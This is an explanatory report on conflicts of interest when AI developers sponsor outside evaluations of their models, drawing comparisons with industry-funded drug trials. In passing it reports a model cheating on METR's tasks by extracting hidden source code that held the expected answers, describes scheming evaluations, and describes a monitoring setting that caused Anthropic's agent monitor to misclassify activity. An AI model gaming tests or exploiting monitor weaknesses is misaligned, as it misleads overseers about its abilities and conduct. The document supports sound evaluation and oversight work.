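# Conflicts of interest when AI developers pay outside firms to test their models

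## What is a commissioned AI test, and where does the conflict of interest lie?

Companies that build AI models, or AI developers, test them for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards. For example, they check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people it works for. Their own staff do most of this work, but since 2023 the larger developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also asked outside organisations, called evaluators, to do part of it. A commissioned evaluation is a test that a developer requests and supports with money, computing or access to the model. The developer is then the test's sponsor, meaning that it supports the test and stands to gain or lose by the result.

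A long-standing complaint about in-house testing is that companies write the tests "and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). An outside tester with its own methods should solve this problem, but it usually works at the developer's invitation, and often on the developer's money. Medicine has had the same arrangement for decades, with drug companies paying for the trials of their own drugs.

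### Kinds of outside testing

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort spent getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training or repeated tries. With too little elicitation, a strong model will look weak. Evaluators use similar set-ups to look for bad tendencies. Apollo Research, which specialises in scheming (when a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models for signs of deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* page reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

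In red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards by whatever route works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes routes such as long conversations that gradually wear down a model's refusals, forbidden requests in new wording, and unusual notations for dangerous chemicals. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed one proves little because, as the Forum concedes, the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill.

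In a review of methods, outside assessors examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI planned to let anyone download and retrain. To see how bad the worst case was, OpenAI itself retrained the model for harmful purposes, and it asked outside assessors to criticise the procedure. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiment. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. A review like this can expose a badly designed test, but, as the Forum notes, it cannot catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the test.

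The newest kind is the embedded assessment, in which the evaluator's staff get roughly an employee's access to the developer's internal systems, colleagues and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the usual practice, where the evaluator sends queries over the internet to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. The paper dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026. In that assessment, an employee of METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI models can do on their own, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Among the flaws METR found was a single setting that, once changed, caused the system to misclassify agents' activity and made monitoring much less likely. METR doubted that anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's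 infrastructure would have spotted it. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with another research group, Redwood Research.

### One engagement from start to finish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an example of a commissioned test done without a fee. METR accepts only access to models and free use of them for such work.

The conflict of interest begins with the developer choosing its own evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations and labels twelve of them "partnership". The other three, done without company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. METR sometimes tests other companies' models uninvited after release, but before release an evaluator can only get access through the developer.

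The contract can also restrict what an assessor publishes. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, and the publication clause requires them to submit a paper for written approval before publishing it. Under the same clause, OpenAI's confidential information includes the output of an unreleased model and anything the assessor creates by using that model, so it can include the assessor's own results.

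METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it access to the model's final checkpoint and a "railfree" version with safeguards removed. OpenAI also let METR see the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. In addition, OpenAI provided a set-up guide for its coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. This was hard to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.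 Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR published all three figures but did not trust any of them. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. It based this conclusion on the long-run trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to review and approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was about confidentiality, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording because of it. METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

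The last step is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's test results at release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes sections on work by Apollo Research and by the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute. Because the developer compiles the card, it decides how outside findings are presented alongside its own.

### The parts of a drug trial

Suppose a company wants to test its new pill for high blood pressure. As the trial's sponsor, it writes a protocol, a plan that fixes in advance who will take the pill, at what dose and for how long, and how statisticians will analyse the results. The protocol names a comparator, which is what the other patients take, such as a dummy pill or an older drug. It also names endpoints, the measurements used to judge the pill. The primary endpoint, the decisive one, might be the fall in blood pressure after twelve weeks or the number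 of heart attacks over five years, which are very different tests of a pill.

Sponsors of drug trials often pay a contract research organisation to recruit the hospitals, keep the records and manage the data. These firms are the closest equivalent in medicine to a paid AI evaluator, but they normally follow the sponsor's protocol, whereas METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tasks. However, a drug trial's sponsor has to hand over the pills, while an AI developer can keep the model on its own computers throughout and decide which version the evaluator sees.

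Finally, a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. Commissioned AI tests have no settled equivalent of this step. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the bodies that would be needed to license AI evaluators, assign them to developers and check their work, and notes that many of these bodies do not yet exist or have no mandate for the job.

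### What a conflict of interest is

In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate finding about the model. The secondary interest may be income, but the committee also counts professional advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it corrupts more.

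On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so pointing one out isn't an accusation. For example, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. In the same report, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and looks forward to more work with developers. SecureBio therefore had a conflict of interest and still published a result that was unwelcome to its sponsor, though one report can't show how evaluators behave in general.

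The committee saw problems with ignoring the circumstances and judging each evaluator by its conduct or each finding on its merits. Outsiders can seldom establish motives, it argued, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Most of the people who depend on the findings cannot check them, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many professional decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on either side. Choosing among METR's three time horizons is a good example. An evaluator that published only the most convenient one could have plausibly defended the choice, and might not have noticed why it seemed so reasonable. The committee warned that influence can operate unconsciously and that even small gifts may be enough.

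An evaluator with a conflict of interest may be entirely sincere, unlike one that commits fraud by inventing scores. A conflict of interest also differs from honest error. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into the live systems of other organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports Anthropic's explanation that the test systems had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, the firm Irregular. If that account is right, nobody stood to gain from the mistake. Errors of this sort can shift a result in either direction, so they should partly cancel out over many tests. A conflict of interest, if it has any effect, shifts results in the sponsor's favour each time, so running more tests under the same arrangement will not remove the bias.

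### The sponsor's hold on the evaluator

The developer chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one next time. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that depending on continued demand gives evaluators a reason to produce favourable assessments. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) raises the same concern about evaluators that also sell other services to the companies they assess.

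Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Risky mortgage securities ended up with top grades. A disappointed AI developer has fewer alternatives than a bank had because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous work on the most advanced models. But there are also few developers, so an evaluator can hardly afford to lose one as a customer. And where no law requires an outside test, a developer can simply choose not to have one.

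A good reputation is worth money to an evaluator, which gives it a reason not to go easy on the developer paying for the test. How strong that reason is depends on whether outsiders could find out that a test had been too lenient, and they often lack the access to repeat it.

The developer's influence also goes beyond payment, since it controls nearly everything else that the evaluator needs. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of restricted access and very short deadlines. Control over information may matter even more. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it relied on a list of assurances from the company. OpenAI told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published the list and stated that it had verified none of it. There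 is no sign that any of these assurances was false, but an evaluator in this position, paid or unpaid, depends on the developer for the facts it needs to judge whether its own test was any good.

### Why the developer might pay anyway

Despite these objections, the case for letting developers pay for outside tests is fairly strong. Developers have the models, so no test before release can happen without them. They also have much of the expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues would give governments a large role in the most sensitive areas, but they accept that many of the necessary skills and data sit in the private sector, and that public agencies can be slow to build capacity in a new field. Finally, developers have the money. Good testing is expensive, and an evaluator without funds will soon close.

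Another argument is that it is fairer for developers to pay than taxpayers or users, because developers profit from their models and create the risks. Kalkar and colleagues add an economic argument, drawn from Steven Shavell's 1983 work on safety regulation. A party engaged in a risky activity usually knows more about the risk than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Making that party pay for outside verification addresses both problems.

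Some evaluators agree, though they have an obvious stake in the answer. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo Research asks clients for fair market value, at least until the field develops a better arrangement, and refuses any work where the pay depends on the outcome. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that it never ties payment to results. This rule stops a developer from buying a particular finding, but the developer can still consider this year's findings when deciding whom to hire next year.

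The case for sponsor payment is therefore about who should bear the cost, and it leaves open who should choose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the two. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would select and pay the evaluators. Their model is American drug regulation, where since 1992 companies have paid fees that finance the FDA's review while the agency keeps the decision. That precedent is only partial, because the fees pay for the review of a trial's results. The company usually still designs and pays for the trial itself, and chooses the contractor that runs it.

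## Who pays the organisations that test AI models, and on what terms?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the broadest count of who runs and funds AI tests. The researchers found 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and traced each one to the organisation responsible for it and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations. Other organisations did the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

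The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards. For example, Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than two months later, although it declined to give a formal assessment of it. Some evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce, though this is probably true of most fields. An evaluator that falls out with one funder may therefore have few others to turn to.

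The map is also missing a lot, because it can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so a test that a developer leaves out isn't counted. A count also gives one benchmark score the same weight as weeks of investigation. Knowing who funds an organisation isn't enough to show who paid for a particular test, since a charity can get most of its money from donations and still charge for one job.

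Contracts may explain part of the silence. Excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements with assessors list "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. An assessor bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to publish its own fee. But OpenAI sometimes agrees to disclosure, and several evaluators have publicly described their terms. These descriptions show that developers support evaluators in quite different ways.

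### Fees

OpenAI has a standing offer to pay its outside assessors with money, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline because of what OpenAI calls their "organizational philosophy". The company also uses individual specialists. Before releasing GPT-5, for instance, it asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much the answers would help a novice.

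OpenAI doesn't give payment amounts in its policy. An evaluator can manage without a fee that covers 2% of its budget, but it needs one that covers 60% to stay open. Readers of a system card would want to know which applied, and they can't tell from OpenAI's assurance that it never ties payment to results.

A reader also cannot assume that an outside tester received a fee. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI developers, OpenAI said it had commissioned outside testing of its o3 model. It named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security-testing firm now called Irregular. The institutes are government bodies and METR refuses fees, so "commissioned" here can only mean that OpenAI arranged the tests.

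Organisations that do charge usually aim to charge the full price. Apollo's policy, described in the previous section, is to ask for fair market value. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, has a similar rule for its work with industry. According to its *support us* page, Epoch AI charges at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners, and puts any profit back into its mission, mainly public research.

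Charging developers more than cost and spending the surplus on public research is a sensible answer to the worry that a charity might work cheaply for some of the world's richest companies. But it doesn't reduce the evaluator's dependence on developers and may increase it, because the more a contract contributes to the evaluator's public research, the more the evaluator loses if the developer doesn't renew it. An evaluator could avoid this by charging only its costs, but then donors would be paying for part of a service to the developer.

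### Free computing, access and office space

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. Its money comes from donations by foundations, pooled funds and other individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill the use of their models, so free tokens are in effect free computing.

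How much this matters depends on what the tokens are for. If OpenAI lets METR run a new model free of charge to test it, the tokens are part of the cost of the test, like the pills a drug company supplies for a trial. But METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering. Those tokens are closer to a general subsidy, since METR would otherwise have to pay for the computing or do less of the work.

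Neither Transluce, a non-profit research lab, nor its staff will take payment for its assessment work inside OpenAI, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. All of this support is for the assessment, and little of it would be useful to Transluce afterwards.

Support in kind gives a developer a different sort of influence from a fee, because an evaluator can spend cash as it likes but can use only the models and records that the developer opens to it. Under the agreement, Transluce may ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves each member of the visiting team and may screen them for security problems and conflicts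 of interest. There are good reasons to vet people who will see unreleased models, but it is odd for the company being assessed to check its assessors for conflicts of interest.

Some evaluators also do research with the developers they assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several projects with OpenAI, including a stress test of training meant to prevent scheming and a study of how models' behaviour changes when they are aware of being tested. Such work builds expertise that an evaluator needs, and would be hard to do without access to the developer's models. It also brings the evaluator publications and standing, which are secondary interests in the Institute of Medicine committee's sense even when no payment is involved.

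### Paying for the test itself

A developer can also pay to have a test built. In 2024, shortly after releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic announced that it would fund outside organisations to build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that the company wanted benchmarks that could measure advanced abilities and would use them to evaluate its own upcoming models. There is a good case for developers to fund benchmarks, because good ones are expensive to build and anyone can then use them. But unlike an ordinary fee, this funding raises the issues of whether the sponsor sees the test questions in advance and whether everyone else knows that it paid.

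OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch had recruited professional mathematicians to write the problems. It made OpenAI's funding public only in December, around the time that OpenAI announced o3 and its record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing about the funding, and they also learned that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions.

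A developer with that access could, in principle, train a model on the test problems. Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do so, and that it would check scores with problems OpenAI had not seen. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement. Epoch's contract had restricted what it could disclose until about the time of o3's launch. In January 2025 Epoch conceded that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

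Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and any data access agreements with industry, the two facts that people lacked in November 2024. Companies can still fund benchmarks and may still see the questions, but readers can take that into account when they judge a score. The case also suggests that an evaluator needs to settle disclosure before it signs, because Epoch had already agreed to terms that kept it from answering promptly when the mathematicians started asking questions.

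The problem is more permanent for firms that publish rankings of models. LMArena, which ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers, started as an academic project and began selling evaluation services to model developers in 2025, so it now ranks its own potential customers. Such a firm has strong reasons not to sell places in its ranking, because a ranking that nobody trusts has no commercial value. The risk is smaller favours, such as giving a paying customer better data about why its models lose.

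### The embedded programmes of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on each leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes (passage reproduced in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei said that Anthropic would give this access immediately, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

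Amodei pointed to a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and the bank can't dismiss or replace them. The AI programmes, by contrast, are voluntary, and each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates terms with them.

Anthropic began with METR, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. METR takes no fee for this or any of its other risk assessments. On 5 November the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),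 which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report.

Anthropic's other main partner is the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, in the lead. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The announcement describes an investment by both companies, so the sum should not be read as Accenture's fee. Its size suggests that evaluation could become a much larger business than it has been so far, when a handful of non-profits have done most of the well-known work.

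Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it probably wouldn't depend on any single AI developer, as a small evaluator with three or four possible customers might. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could reduce that income. A large firm can therefore satisfy the rule on dependence and still have a considerable interest in the result. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

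OpenAI divided the work among several organisations. In a document of 22 September, it set out four areas for outside review and said it expected assessors to take different parts according to their expertise (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors.

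A team of six from Apollo was to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team would look for signs that models try to undermine the controls placed on them, and study whether training encourages this and whether anyone could detect it. METR planned to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests had missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR would set its own priorities within that run. It also had a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess the systems that monitor models.

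Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December, to assess the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The assessment focuses on how well the tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing what happens inside a model, is closer to a supplier. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to help monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's research staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the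 report is right, Goodfire has shown that it values its independence, but it has also learned what OpenAI might pay to buy it. That gives Goodfire a financial interest in the company it is assessing that a list of fees would not reveal.

The four embedded assessors therefore do not all have the same financial terms, and a reader deciding how much weight to give each one's findings has to look up its terms separately.

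The outside assessors at OpenAI did not get the same access as employees either. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and by December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assignment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

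Mowshowitz welcomed the programme all the same, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to have one and the partners were credible.

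## How much does a sponsor's money change the results of clinical trials?

Medicine has much better evidence than AI does on whether a sponsor's money changes what evaluators report. A list of who pays whom can't show this, but for about thirty years medical researchers have sorted clinical trials by funder and counted how often the trials in each group favour the sponsor's product. They have published hundreds of such studies, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

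### The Cochrane review

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the standard summary. It was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, and covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).

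A risk ratio is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate in another. If 50 of 100 independently funded studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies will. If the sponsor's influence caused the whole gap, about 14 of those 64 studies, or 22%, would not have favoured the drug with independent funding.

The gap was a little wider for conclusions, meaning what the researchers wrote about the product after seeing their results. The ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), or 67 studies in the same example. Results and conclusions also matched less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they matched in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. A doctor who reads only the conclusions of a sponsored paper therefore runs a greater risk of being misled than one who reads the results. However,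 only six papers had compared results with conclusions, and Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate.

An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), found a much bigger difference, with an odds ratio of 4.05. The odds are the number of studies that favour the drug divided by the number that don't, so if 50% of independent studies favoured the drug, about 80% of sponsored ones would. The two reviews pooled different sets of studies, so the fall from 80% to 64% doesn't prove that sponsors have become less influential. But anyone who still quotes the fourfold figure is probably overstating the problem.

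### Why the usual checks miss the difference

Sponsored trials don't seem to be sloppier than other trials. Reviewers of medical evidence have a standard list of checks for a trial's risk of bias. They ask whether chance alone decided who got the drug, and whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment. They also ask whether patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the paper left out some of the planned outcomes.

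Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and independent studies on any of these checks except blinding (whether people in the trial knew who was getting which treatment), where sponsored studies did better. In the 2003 review, none of the 13 studies that examined methods rated industry-funded research as poorer. Sponsored trials still favour the sponsor more, even though they do at least as well as other trials on measures of quality.

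The most likely reason is that the checks measure how well a trial answers its question, not whether researchers should have asked it. A company can randomise and blind a trial perfectly while comparing its new drug with too low a dose of an old one. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* says money can affect a study that looks sound through how researchers frame the question, how they actually carry out the study and how fully they report it. Lisa Bero, who worked on both reviews, said when the Cochrane update came out that there was no validated way to detect such biases (Medical Xpress, 2017).

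This weakens the case for keeping AI evaluators honest by inspecting only their methods. An evaluator could use clean code, enough repetitions and careful scoring on a test that was unlikely to embarrass the developer.

### Perhaps companies just fund better drugs

Industry-funded trials may also come out well more often because companies are good at choosing drugs that work, without anyone biasing the results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance for people who write trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for an industry-funded trial in the last phase before approval. A company would be foolish to spend that on a drug it expected to fail. The Cochrane figures can't rule out this explanation, because they come from studies that often compared trials of different drugs, at different doses, in different patients.

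*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined trials that compared one statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another. Among the industry-funded trials, the odds of a significant result favoring the tested drug were about 20 times as high when its maker had paid. The confidence interval ran from 4 to 93, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the direction was clear.

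Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, then examined 183 statin trials, treating each drug at each dose as a separate treatment. They found no clear evidence that a given dose of a statin, such as atorvastatin, lowered cholesterol more when its maker paid for the trial. The average difference between industry and other trials was 1.77 milligrams per decilitre, and zero was well within the interval around that estimate. They concluded that real differences between drugs and doses explained the earlier findings.

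Both teams could be right. If a company compares a high dose of its own statin with a low dose of a rival's, its drug will win even if every cholesterol reading is accurate. Counting wins, as Bero and colleagues did, captures the advantage from the higher dose, while matching by dose removes it. The NHS's *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* summarises a reply in which critics made roughly this point, objecting that Naci and colleagues had not examined whether companies gave their own drug the stronger dose.

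The statin trials are therefore good evidence that sponsors weren't distorting the measurements, but they don't show whether sponsors chose comparisons that favoured their own drugs. Cholesterol is also measured in a laboratory, which leaves a sponsor less room for influence than an outcome that depends on somebody's judgement.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Trials of psychiatric drugs are a case of that kind, because a clinician watches the patient and fills in a rating scale. The economist Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. It is the most careful attempt so far to separate a sponsor's influence from its choice of drug.

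Oostrom opens with the antidepressant Effexor, which its maker Wyeth repeatedly tested against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove anything, so she assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were randomised and double-blind (neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug).

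The calculation is simplest for paroxetine against a placebo. In trials with its maker's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded (their depression score fell by at least half), compared with 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on the placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Some trials enrol patients who improve more on any treatment, and comparing only the response rates on paroxetine would make that look like an effect of the money.

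Across all the pairs of drugs, the maker's involvement raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. That is about half the average advantage in the data, which was 0.35. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by 10 percentage points, and the average chance was 24%.

Oostrom found that the innocent explanation is partly true. The drugs that companies test are more effective than those that universities and governments test. Companies also choose weaker drugs for comparison. But neither habit can explain a difference between trials of the same two drugs, and Oostrom still found a sponsorship effect in those trials.

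Timing is the main remaining alternative explanation. A drug wins approval partly because its early trials went well, and some of that will have been luck. Later trials, which are less often sponsored by the drug's maker, would then look worse even if sponsors didn't bias the results. When Oostrom adjusted for how long after approval each trial appeared, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14, and it was about the same when she dropped every trial from before approval. This kind of luck therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of the effect.

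Some of her other checks give smaller effects. Weighting trials by their number of patients cuts the effect to 0.10, so a good deal of it comes from small trials. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. Much of the variation comes from companies testing each other's drugs, where there are two opposing interests. The effect was 0.16 between industry-funded and independent trials, the comparison that matters most to anyone who wants to replace company money with public money.

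Oostrom found little sign that favourable trial design produces the sponsorship effect. Sponsored and other trials of the same pair of treatments had similar lengths, doses and numbers of patients, and the features she could observe explained about 4% of the effect. The margin of error on that share is very wide, from −38% to 45%, and she had no data on subtler features such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

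Selective publication explained far more of the sponsorship effect. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and this link was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Oostrom looked for 163 preregistered antidepressant trials in her data and found results for only 23% of them. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she did have, including them would shrink the sponsorship effect by between half and nine-tenths, depending on how many are missing. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, but it fits her finding that the effect became smaller after medical journals began to require registration.

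Unpublished trials would also explain part of the Cochrane puzzle. The usual checks can detect an outcome omitted from a paper, but not a trial that was never published. Every published trial might then be reported honestly while the published record as a whole is biased in the sponsor's favor. Similarly, a reader of several honest reports on an AI model would need to know how many others the developer had commissioned.

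### Evidence for a small effect, or none

Other studies that compared similar trials have found a smaller effect. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) drew on 264 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of a similar treatment for a similar condition. Within each meta-analysis, researchers had compared the size of the benefit in commercially funded trials with that in the rest. The overall ratio was 0.95, where a figure below 1 means that commercial trials exaggerate the benefit. The confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.06, so commercial funding may have had no effect.

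The average combines two kinds of study that the researchers had planned to compare. Studies that looked only at whether a company had paid gave a ratio of 1.06, with no sign of exaggeration, while those that looked at whether the company had been in a position to influence the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). Suppose that 50 of 100 untreated people get worse, and an independent trial finds that a treatment cuts this to 44. At a ratio of 0.88, a trial under the company's influence would put the number at about 41.

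This finding comes from one subgroup analysis, and Nejstgaard and colleagues say it needs confirmation. If it holds up, it suggests that control over a trial does more damage than money alone. That would be important for AI testing, because an evaluator may refuse all payment and still depend on the developer for access, information and permission to publish.

A larger project by many of the same researchers makes the answer less clear. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes the project's database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the database gave a figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding in general, but didn't test who had influence. It isn't the project's main analysis, and more than a third of the trials didn't report their funding.

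Nejstgaard and colleagues measured how large the benefit was, while the Cochrane review counted how often a study favoured the sponsor. A small increase in the measured benefit can make a borderline trial's result favourable, so these small effects are consistent with a 27% rise in favourable results.

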